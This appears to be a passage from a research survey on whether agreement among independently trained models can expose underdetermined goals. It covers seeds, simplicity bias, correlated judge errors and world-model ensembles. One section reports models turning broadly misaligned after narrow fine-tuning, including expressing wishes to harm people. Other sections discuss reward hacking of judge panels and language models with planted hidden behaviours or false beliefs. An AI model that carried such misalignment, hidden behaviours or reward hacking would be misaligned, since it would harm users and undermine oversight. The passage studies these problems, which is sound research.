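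1. For about 16 steps, all the models give every word a similar probability, so they hardly differ.
2. Up to about step 256, they learn how common each word is and become more alike.
3. Up to about step 2,000, they begin to use context and quickly grow apart.
4. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again. The smallest do not, and they end up about as different as they were before training.

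The models' average loss fell throughout, so during the third phase they were improving on average while becoming less alike. A good loss is therefore weak evidence that another seed would have given the same predictions. Predictions of nouns, verbs and adjectives varied more between seeds than predictions of words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, the models ended up further apart than they had started.

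The larger models' convergence suggests that seeds may matter less at the scale of current systems, but 410 million parameters is far too small to settle this. Models with similar average predictions can also differ in an important way, as the BERT copies did.

*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) has the same limitation. It tests three seeds in each of 96 configurations on 34 grammatical phenomena. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst seed had a median of 0.02 and a mean of 0.061. The few phenomena with larger gaps tended to be those the models had learned less well, so weak learning probably caused much of the remaining spread. The small gaps elsewhere were on the kind of grammar the models were expected to learn.

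### Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated questions. After training on code with hidden security flaws, for example, some models express a wish to harm people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The training examples do not specify whether the model should write insecure code only when asked for code or behave badly everywhere.

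In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds for each. They scored the models' completions of 240 neutral prompts for alignment on a scale from 0 to 10, and compared each model with a version fine-tuned on secure code. The table shows how much lower the insecure-code version scored. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

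| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Only the first two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became broadly misaligned with both seeds. The next three did so with one seed, and the other seven with neither. The seeds agreed for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, but both runs had generalized in the unwanted way.

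The middle three models all scored lower after insecure training with either seed. One seed's effect can be significant and the other's not without the two differing significantly from each other, so these results don't show that the seed decides between good and bad behaviour. The second seed also had the larger effect in all five models. This would happen by chance about 3% of the time, but the seed may also have put the training examples in a more harmful order for every model.

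Two seeds are too few to estimate how often a model becomes misaligned. If neither run shows misalignment, the true rate could still be as high as 78% at the usual 5% level, so the seven unaffected models could still become misaligned fairly often.

The training data matter at least as much as the seed. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned. Less obvious features of the data, such as answer length, can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) first found that a little training on safe financial advice quickly realigned a misaligned model and protected it against further bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again.

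The length of training also made a large difference. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model every few steps and looked for the last version without significant misalignment. On average, this version had learned 93% of the insecure coding task. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of it by step 8 of 40 with both seeds, and misalignment appeared only later. A tolerance of seven points in coding skill would therefore admit both an aligned and a misaligned version of the same model, but retraining to the end with new seeds would never have produced the aligned one.

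### The search for better-aligned runs with equal loss

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They hoped that some runs would settle on a solution that fit the advice equally well without the broad misalignment.

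The measure was the largest alignment gap between two runs where the better-aligned run also had lower training loss. On 24 general questions, the largest gap in harmlessness was 18.8 points out of 100. It shrank to 4.1 on 200 questions, so the larger gap was probably mostly luck. Runs with lower training loss were generally less aligned.

This is good evidence that none of the runs found a much better-aligned solution with lower loss, but weak evidence that no such solution exists. The search covered one model and one dataset, and it varied little besides the learning rate and its schedule. The loss curves looked similar or eventually converged, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have reached the same minimum. The measure also gives no credit to an aligned run whose loss is even slightly higher than that of the misaligned runs it is compared with.

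The BERT copies show that runs from a single pretrained model can end up in separate regions, so a shared starting point does not by itself explain the null result. A better explanation may be that training is much more likely to reach the broad solution. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found models learn general misalignment much more easily than the narrow kind. If a narrow solution exists but is hard to reach, the training procedure largely determines which solution the model learns, even though the data allow either. Training a model to fit the financial advice while penalizing changes in its answers to unrelated questions would test this more directly than trying another set of schedules.

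The null result is compatible with the success of early stopping because the two studies matched models on different measures. If a model's coding skill levels off while its training loss keeps falling, a set of models with equal skill can include both aligned and misaligned versions, while a set with nearly equal loss includes only misaligned ones. Designers who care mainly about the skill should define the set by skill.

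### The cost of repeating each stage

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat, even for very large models. Each run in Schreiber and Goldstein's main experiment used 5,400 examples and 43 training steps, and trained only small components added to the model. If an example has 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), one run processes 2.7 million. Pretraining on 10 trillion tokens would process almost 4 million times as many. Even a hundred fine-tuning runs would use very little compute compared with pretraining the model again.

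This explains why most seed studies of large models repeat only fine-tuning, although the reward model results suggest that pretraining matters more. A design like Eisenstein and colleagues' gets more comparisons from a few pretraining runs. Five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each give 300 pairs of models, of which 50 share a pretraining run and 250 do not. Comparing disagreement in the two kinds of pair shows how much a study would miss by repeating only fine-tuning.

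For the largest models, even five pretraining runs are usually impractical. Developers can fine-tune several existing base models instead, though these differ in more than their seed and may still share errors. They can also use smaller models to measure the effect of pretraining seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues have released all 15 of their pretrained models, so other researchers can repeat the fine-tuning stage without doing the pretraining themselves.

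## Why all the models can learn the same shortcut

A sample of models reveals an underdetermined goal only if at least one of them has learned a different rule from the others. Sometimes they all learn the same rule, which can happen because training strongly favours one simple feature or because the models share data, an architecture or a pretrained network.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural network training to settle on simple rules even when more complicated ones fit the data just as well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, because one class lies above a threshold and the other below it. In a "5-slab" feature, the classes alternate across five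 bands, so the boundary needs four pieces.

Researchers built artificial data with one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, each of which perfectly predicted the label by itself. To see which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values across examples, which broke its connection with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others at once had no effect. The networks could learn the other features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the researchers removed the linear one. On similar data, changing the optimizer, activation function or scale of the initial weights didn't change which features the networks used.

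The same paper demonstrates how this affects a group of models. The researchers trained networks separately on each of two datasets and combined their predictions into ensembles. In the first dataset, every feature was a 5-slab, so none was simpler than the rest. Different initial weights led the networks to use different features. Training data were scarce and each network reached only about 75% accuracy, but ensembles of five and ten improved on this by about 15% and 20%.

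The second dataset had several 7-slab features that predicted the label perfectly and one linear feature that was uninformative for half of the examples. A network that uses only the linear feature has to guess on that half, so its expected accuracy is at most 75%. Every network still used the linear feature, and they all made mistakes on the same examples. Ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks stayed at 75% accuracy.

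A single network scored about 75% in both cases, so its accuracy can't distinguish them. Comparing networks can, but their agreement is misleading because it occurs when they have all missed the better features. Training models to disagree on purpose is meant to solve this problem.

The shortcut in the second dataset lowered accuracy, so someone who knew that a perfect score was possible would have looked for a better rule. The shortcut in CoinRun doesn't lower the score during training, so no one would have that reason to look for one.

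### How the simple feature wins

Two features that predict the label compete from the start of training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* gives a condition for which one gets ahead in a simplified network. That paper (2026) lets $\beta_s$ and $\beta_c$ be the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature. If $\alpha$ is the share of examples on which the shortcut matches the label, the shortcut initially grows faster exactly when

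$$\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c.$$

A shortcut that is 20% stronger than the intended feature gets ahead if it matches the label in more than about 92% of examples. If it always matches, any advantage in strength is enough.

If a model learns a shortcut faster than the intended feature early in training, the shortcut's lead can become permanent. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a small network whose inputs are all $+1$ or $-1$. The correct label depends on whether the first two inputs differ, which neither input reveals alone. The third input is the shortcut, and it matches the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of examples.

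At first, the network's reliance on the shortcut grows exponentially. Soon the network classifies most examples correctly and confidently, and those examples then have little influence on further training. With the usual logistic loss, an example's influence is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. An example at 99% therefore has one fiftieth of the influence of an example at 50%. The remaining training signal is too weak for the network to learn the real rule.

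LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on the exceptions, even when the model has enough data that it could have learned the real rule had the shortcut been absent. The probability of this result, taken over random initial weights and batches of data, approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows, so training with almost any seed produces the same shortcut under these conditions. We should expect any bias this strong to produce a near-unanimous sample, like the 512 maze agents with one clear outlier.

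The proof requires $\lambda$ to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When the exceptions remain a fixed share of the data, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule as well, without forgetting the shortcut. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) describes a similar setting in which some runs generalize quickly, some slowly and some not at all. Its explanation is that once a network has fully learned the shortcut, the ordinary examples lose their influence and the exceptions drive the rest of training. So models trained from different seeds are probably more likely to disagree when the data contain some evidence against the shortcut than when the shortcut fits every example.

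More data of the same kind helps only in the first of these cases. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule $p$ has a total cost of

$$L(p) + N\,D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct its predictions. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and costs 0.1 extra bits per example, while the intended rule takes 1,100 bits and costs nothing extra. The shortcut is cheaper up to 10,000 examples, and the intended rule is cheaper beyond that.

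On ordinary CoinRun levels, $D$ is the same for both rules, so $N$ doesn't affect the comparison and an ideal learner always chooses the rule with the shorter description. Marty and colleagues also show that more data can do harm by making it worthwhile to learn a complicated but unreliable cue. In their experiments with coloured, watermarked digits, networks switched between features in the order the theory predicts. However, real networks only approximate the ideal learner that the theory describes.

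### Shared data, architecture and ancestry

Changing the architecture may not remove simplicity bias. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* gives one explanation of the bias for fully connected networks, convolutional networks and networks with attention. It defines a simple solution as one that needs few hidden units, which include convolutional kernels and attention heads. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues found a practical sign of this when they trained three kinds of network on the same artificial data and one small change to the inputs fooled all of them.

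The optimizer may matter more than the architecture. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) examines how simplicity bias differs between optimizers. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues saw no difference between three common ones, but if every model in a sample was trained with the same optimizer, that optimizer could still be responsible for their agreement.

Models are even more alike if they share most of their weights. Some methods save computation by storing one network and a small adjustment for each ensemble member. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) tested one such method with four members on handwritten digits. The members almost never disagreed, even on data unlike the training set, whereas separately trained networks disagreed substantially. Anyone who used this method to look for undetermined goals would have found nothing, for reasons unrelated to the data.

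Sharing a base model has a weaker but still measurable effect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studies language models that judge other models' answers. Two judges trained from the same base model with different seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge to a panel was equivalent to adding only 0.11 of an independent judge.

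Choosing models from different families helps only somewhat. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models in which questions they got right was 0.67 if they came from the same family and 0.53 if they didn't. Much of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the questions, since a blurred picture is hard for every model. The gap between the two figures is better evidence of inherited errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, however, the advantage of mixing families varied by dataset.

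Shared errors are hardest to notice when there are few possible answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that if all the models are wrong but give different answers, their disagreement exposes the failure. This can't happen on a yes-or-no question, because models that are all wrong must agree.

### Pretrained encoders that hide a feature

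Many systems use a pretrained encoder, a network that turns an image or text into a list of numbers. Developers freeze the encoder and train only a small classifier, called a head, on its output. If the encoder gives two images the same output, all heads, whatever their random seeds, will agree that the two images belong to the same class.

Outputs that are close but not identical cause a milder form of the problem. *CANDOR* (Tayebi Arasteh, Nebelung and Truhn, 2026), a study of encoders for medical images, derives a limit for outputs of length 1. If the outputs for two images have a cosine similarity of 0.95, they are about 0.32 apart. A head whose score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance can give the two images scores that differ by at most about $0.32L$. It can still separate them, but only by a small margin.

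An encoder may also record a feature and then lose it when summarizing the whole image. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues describe work by Muthyala and colleagues on chest X-rays with small artificial changes. Classifiers could detect the changes from the encoder's output for the affected patches, but did no better than chance when they used its summary of the whole image. Agreement among classifiers that used the summary would therefore not be evidence that an X-ray was normal.

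Using several encoders reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues compared 11 encoders on 12 findings in chest X-rays. For each encoder, they looked for images that showed a finding but were placed closer to images without it. In 655 of 660 comparisons, two encoders misplaced more of the same images than chance would predict.

They then trained a head on each encoder and looked at 263 cases that most of the encoders had misplaced. A single head missed 42.6% of these on average, and a majority vote of all 11 missed 41.8%, so voting hardly helped. At least one head detected the finding in 95.1% of the cases, and all 11 missed it in the other 4.9%. If their misses had been independent, all 11 would have missed only about 0.01% of the cases. Wrong labels, unusually hard cases and the low resolution of the stored images could all contribute to this overlap, along with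 the encoders themselves.

### Shared and individual error

When models give numerical scores, a short calculation shows how much error can escape a comparison between them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply it to reward models and language models that judge answers. Let $q$ be the true quality of an answer and $r_j$ the score from judge $j$. In the simplest case,

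$$r_j = q + c + u_j,$$

where $c$ is an error that all the judges share and $u_j$ is judge $j$'s individual error. All these errors average zero over the possible answers and are independent of one another. Each judge's total error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation $\rho$ between two judges' errors is the share of that variance that comes from $c$.

Disagreement is the average squared distance between each judge's score and the mean score of all $J$ judges. The mean contains $q$ and $c$ too, so both cancel, and only the individual errors contribute:

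$$\text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

Averaging the scores has the opposite effect. The individual errors partly cancel and the shared error remains in full:

$$\text{variance of the mean error} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (J-1)\rho}{J}.$$

These two quantities always add up to $\sigma^2$. So for judges of a given accuracy, a higher correlation means that less of the error appears as disagreement and more of it is in the mean, where comparing the judges can't detect it. The table shows this for five judges with $\sigma^2 = 1$. The last column gives the number of independent judges whose average would be as accurate as the average of these five.

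| Correlation $\rho$ | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean error | Equivalent independent judges |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Disagreement in the fourth row is a tenth of what it is in the first, but the error of the mean is more than four times as large. Someone who took low disagreement as a sign of accuracy would therefore choose the less accurate panel.

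Adding judges doesn't solve this, because the variance of the mean error approaches $\rho\sigma^2$ rather than zero as $J$ grows. A panel of any size therefore reduces the variance no more than $1/\rho$ independent judges would. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand judges reduce it about as much as two independent ones.

In a test with four real judges, Afrin and Shihab estimated that the panel was worth about 1.5 independent judges. This estimate may be too low, because they had to measure error against the scores of another learned judge, and that judge's own mistakes look exactly like an error shared by the other four. Averaging helped somewhat in a separate test, where judges had to pick the best of up to 32 answers to a maths problem. Panels of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did.

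Optimization makes shared error more harmful. If the mean score selects the best of $K$ answers, and the errors have roughly bell-shaped distributions, the expected overestimate of the selected answer's quality is at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$, where $v$ is the variance of the mean error. With five judges and 16 answers, this limit rises from 1.05 at $\rho = 0$ to 2.26 at $\rho = 0.9$. It is only an upper limit, but it fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that policies trained on combined reward models exploited the models' shared preference for long summaries.

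### Why the scores can't reveal the shared part

Afrin and Shihab prove that neither disagreement nor any other statistic computed from the judges' scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. Suppose all five judges give a long answer 8 points and a short answer 6. The answers may deserve exactly those scores, or both may deserve 7, with every judge overrating the long answer by a point and underrating the short one by a point. The scores are identical in both cases, so any calculation that uses only the scores gives the same result.

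The general proof is equally short. Choose any function $h$ that assigns a number to each answer and averages zero. Replace the true quality $q$ with $q + h$, and replace every judge's error $e_j$ with $e_j - h$. Then

$$(q + h) + (e_j - h) = q + e_j = r_j,$$

so no score changes, although the shared error is now different. The only ways to choose between these possibilities are to add an assumption about the errors or to bring in evidence from outside the panel, such as answers already known to be correct.

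The same argument applies to goals. If every CoinRun agent runs past a displaced coin, recordings of their moves look the same whether the designers wanted the agents to reach the coin or the end wall.

### A robot model on a slippery floor

In an extreme case, disagreement among models can fall as their errors grow. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) reports this for a world model, a network that predicts the results of a robot's actions so that the robot can plan. Some planners run several such models and stop trusting them when they disagree.

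In the simulated task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. A frozen encoder processed each camera frame, and three separately trained predictors used the last three frames and the planned action to predict the encoder's output for the next frame. To measure physical error, Khan and Šiljak trained another small network to read the block's position from a prediction, then compared that reading with the true position. They ran 200 simulations with and without each change, keeping the starting state and actions the same. The table shows the factor by which each change multiplied each quantity.

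| Change during the run | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| Higher friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, when it happens | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting | no physical change | 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, physical error nearly tripled while disagreement fell by almost a quarter. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery-floor runs. Changing the lighting raised disagreement the most, even though it had no effect on the block.

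The figure of 1.00 for the shove is uninformative, because the predictors had not yet received any frames showing the shove. Two steps later, when they had, disagreement was 0.74 of its normal level.

Disagreement usually rose when the block moved further. The block moved almost twice as far on the slippery floor, so disagreement should have risen there, but it fell. It still fell in all five groups when Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar amounts of movement.

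#### The cause

The encoder's output contained information about the change. A small classifier could use it to tell slippery-floor runs from normal ones with a score of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The block's position was also easy to recover from the output, to within about 3 pixels for a 120-pixel block.

The predictors, however, ignored how the block was moving. Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removes all evidence of motion. Even on the slippery floor, where the block was sliding and the predictors needed to know its motion, this changed their error by less than 3%. Replacing the earlier frames with frames from another run raised the error by 6% to 65%, so the predictors did use the content of those frames, but not the movement between them.

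In the training data, the block moved only while the pusher was touching it, and friction never varied, so the current frame and the action almost determined the next frame. A predictor that ignored the block's motion would therefore have fitted the data about as well as one that used it. All three models learned to ignore the motion, and so did the fully trained model that the system's original developers had released.

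#### Whether more diversity would help

Khan and Šiljak argue that a more varied ensemble would not fix this. New initial weights can change how a predictor extrapolates from the information it uses, but if none of the predictors use the block's motion, that motion can't make their predictions differ. Khan and Šiljak expect that a fix would require a different architecture, such as one that infers friction from recent movement. Training with several levels of friction would very likely fix this case too, but the next change might involve something else that had stayed constant in training.

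The argument is convincing for predictors that all ignore the motion, but it doesn't show that every predictor must ignore it. The encoder's output contains evidence of the slippery floor, so a method that forced predictors to differ there might produce one that uses that evidence. Khan and Šiljak propose a test with different encoders and other sources of variety, but they have not yet run it.

Three models are also too few to rule out other outcomes. Even if all three ignore the motion, a predictor that uses it could still emerge in up to 63% of training runs, at the 5% significance level. The three models were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the released model, which affects the absolute size of their disagreement but matters less for the ratios. The test with copied frames gave the same result on the released model. All the evidence comes from one simulated task. Disagreement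 was informative under normal conditions, where it ranked one-step errors fairly well (a correlation of 0.56).

The predictors have no goals, and on the slippery floor they simply became less accurate. In training, though, both they and the CoinRun agents could ignore a redundant feature, which was the block's motion for the predictors and the coin for the agents.

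## Checking whether agreement can be trusted

Comparing models with one another can't reveal an error that they all share. *Running many AI variants to find correct goal generalization* nevertheless treats agreement as a sign of the intended goal. It suggests running many slightly different copies of an AI and looking for the interpretation on which they converge. Wrong generalizations should differ from copy to copy, while many copies should converge on the right one, making it a "Schelling point", a choice that people settle on without communicating.

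In the proposal's example, someone wants an AI to clear bowling balls from a room and tells it to remove all spherical objects. Two copies of the AI suggest removing the balls, a third would also remove the lamps, and a fourth would also remove human heads. The two that agree are right, or nearly so. If the room also contained a tennis ball, those two copies would presumably remove it too.

### When wrong answers scatter

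The idea works best for something like broken calculators, another of the proposal's examples. A sum has one right answer and endless wrong ones, so two calculators that break independently will rarely show the same wrong number. Let $a$ be the probability that two models are both right and $b$ the probability that both are wrong. Let $s$ be the share of those joint errors on which they give the same wrong answer. When the two models agree, the probability that they are right is

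$$\frac{a}{a + bs}.$$

If each model is independently right half the time, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.25. With 100 equally likely wrong answers, $s$ is 0.01 and an agreed answer is right 99% of the time. With only one possible wrong answer, $s$ is 1 and an agreed answer is right half the time.

Goals may be closer to the second case. Working calculators agree because arithmetic determines the answer, but nothing in the ordinary CoinRun levels leads agents to the coin rather than the wall. According to the proposal, many copies may also settle on the same wrong generalization. The suggested remedies are to randomize the copies and to reword the instruction, for example as "remove all sport utilities". Rewording is the better remedy because it adds information about the goal. In this example, it rules out a round lamp, which isn't sports equipment.

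### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured $s$ on two large collections of multiple-choice answers. On Helm, which covers 71 language models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random. If $s$ were 60%, the two models in the example above would be right on only about 63% of the questions they agreed on.

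More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. In the paper's regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate, this rises to about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points.

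Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this, since they make up a larger share of better models' apparent errors. The questions also test knowledge and reasoning, not goals. Still, the results are strong evidence against assuming that models' wrong answers will differ.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate two reasons why a pair of models may accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, then

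$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With error rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.3, both models accept 3.7% of false claims, compared with 1% if they were independent. Halving the correlation reduces this to about 2.4%, while halving both error rates reduces it to about 1.7%, so a more varied pair can jointly accept more false claims than a more accurate one.

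Since models may share errors to very different degrees, designers need to measure how informative agreement is for their own ensemble.

### Planting a known ambiguity

One way to check whether agreement can be trusted is to create an underdetermined goal on purpose. Designers choose two features that they know how to separate, make them coincide throughout the training data, and train the ensemble in the usual way. Then they run their usual tests to see whether the models disagree. Repeating this with many pairs of features gives a detection rate.

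An experiment on English grammar shows how much this rate can depend on the rest of the data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Moving the main verb's auxiliary to the front and moving the first auxiliary to the front both fit the examples. The two rules differ on sentences like "The unicorn that can sing does move", where the second rule produces "Can the unicorn that sing does move?"

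The question examples were always ambiguous, but other sentences in the training data could favour one rule. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 models with different seeds on each mix of training data. When 10% of these other sentences favoured the correct rule, some models learned that rule and others learned the wrong one, so comparing them would have exposed the ambiguity. With a smaller share, average accuracy on sentences that distinguished the two rules was near zero. Nearly all the models had learned the wrong rule, so even a large ensemble would have shown little disagreement.

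Model size also mattered. On a mix that mostly favoured the correct rule, three-layer models scored around 70% and followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models followed the correct rule, and some followed the wrong one. A test on small models may therefore not predict what an ensemble of larger ones would reveal.

Designers also need to confirm that planting the shortcut worked before counting agreement as a miss. If every model learned the intended rule, there was no shortcut to find. Work on language models with deliberately planted behaviours shows that planting can fail. *AuditBench* (2026) provides a collection of such models for comparing auditing methods. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check on 13 of them, which only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts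 meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did.

A planted belief or behaviour can also be too easy to find. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes language models that researchers trained to believe false facts. Asking the models about surprising beliefs could help expose these facts, apparently because the training documents had presented them as surprising. *How to train your model organism* (2026) surveys earlier studies of planted behaviours and finds that few checked whether the models' internal activations still looked natural.

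An ensemble that detects even well-designed planted ambiguities may still miss natural ones. Suppose it exposes 15 of 20 planted ambiguities, a detection rate of 75% (with a 95% interval of roughly 51% to 91%). Suppose also that the designers initially think there is a 30% chance that their real training data leave the goal undetermined, and that the models would always agree if the data did determine it. When the models agree, that chance falls to about 10% if the ensemble also detects 75% of natural ambiguities, but only to about 26% if it detects 20% of them.

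The planted tests can't show which of these rates applies. Designers can only plant features they have thought of, and they know which situations will separate those features. A natural shortcut may involve a feature nobody has considered, or one that training favours far more strongly than the planted ones. Poor results on the planted tests are more informative than good ones, because an ensemble that misses known ambiguities probably can't be trusted to detect unknown ones.

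### Using a few trusted labels

Designers can use trusted labels to find shared errors directly. They choose some situations that distinguish the candidate goals, specify the intended behaviour in each, and record which models get it wrong. Labels for ordinary situations don't reveal these errors, because every candidate goal gives the right behaviour in those situations.

The simplest check is how often the models are wrong when they all agree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence implied another. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of these. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Some of the items were debatable, though. The reference label was the most common answer among 100 people, and fewer than half of them had chosen it on 22 of the 51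 items that all nine models got wrong.

The same labels can be used to estimate the correlation between the models' errors. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 to 300 items, while the methods in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* use about 100. The estimate requires more labels when the models are accurate, because a model that is right 92% of the time makes only about eight errors in 100 items.

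The correlation is undefined when the agents' errors don't vary. If every CoinRun agent runs past the coin on all 100 labelled levels, the correlation isn't needed, because the labels have already exposed the shared shortcut. If every agent fetches the coin on all 100, the rate of shared failure on levels of that kind is probably below 3%, but this is little evidence about other kinds of level.

The labels can also have the same bias as the models. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) warns that the estimate of shared error is then wrong with no visible sign. The estimate will probably be too low, because shared mistakes that match the labels count as correct. The paper proposes a correction, but every real panel it tested failed the check of the correction's assumptions.

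Gorbett and colleagues show that designers can find some shared errors without labels by asking two models about contradictory claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. Designers can then conclude that the shared error rate is at least 6%, but they can't distinguish the other four errors from correct answers. If the models never contradict themselves, they could share many errors and this check would find none of them.

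### The effective number of models

The average correlation $\rho$ between the errors of $J$ models gives an effective number of independent models,

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}.$$

On a test of judging which of two answers is better, Kohli's nine models had a correlation of 0.44. The formula gives $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.44) \approx 2.0$, so the nine models count as about two independent ones.

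This number measures how much averaging reduces the models' errors, but not how accurate they are. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* compares several panels on the same 400 pairs of answers:

| Panel | Models | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Mixed | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

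The three frontier models have the lowest effective number and the most accurate majority. Their agreement is good evidence because each model is usually right. Adding a second or third model's answer strengthens that evidence very little.

A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes 21 judge configurations with an effective number of about 2.6 that together outperformed each of the 21. Kohli's panel, by contrast, did no better than its best member, or only negligibly better.

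An average correlation can also hide a group of models that fail together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* simulates this by reversing the correct labels on items where a biased group of judges already supported the other answer. With 20% of the labels reversed, the correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority was wrong more often. Designers should therefore check the correlation for each pair of models as well as the average.

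### Varying more than the seed

If the effective number is low, changing the pretraining is often the most useful way to make the models more different. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction data as well as their own, with three seeds for each combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as changing an answer when the same facts are worded differently. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data, and the seed made only a small difference. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining data.

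Choosing models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different families, and keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number from 2.18 to 1.93. Gorbett and colleagues tested probes of models' internal activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly.

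Even a different type of model may repeat the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines 84 confident mistakes by a specialized decision model. Three language models repeated the mistake in 218 of their 252 verdicts on those cases, compared with about 121 expected.

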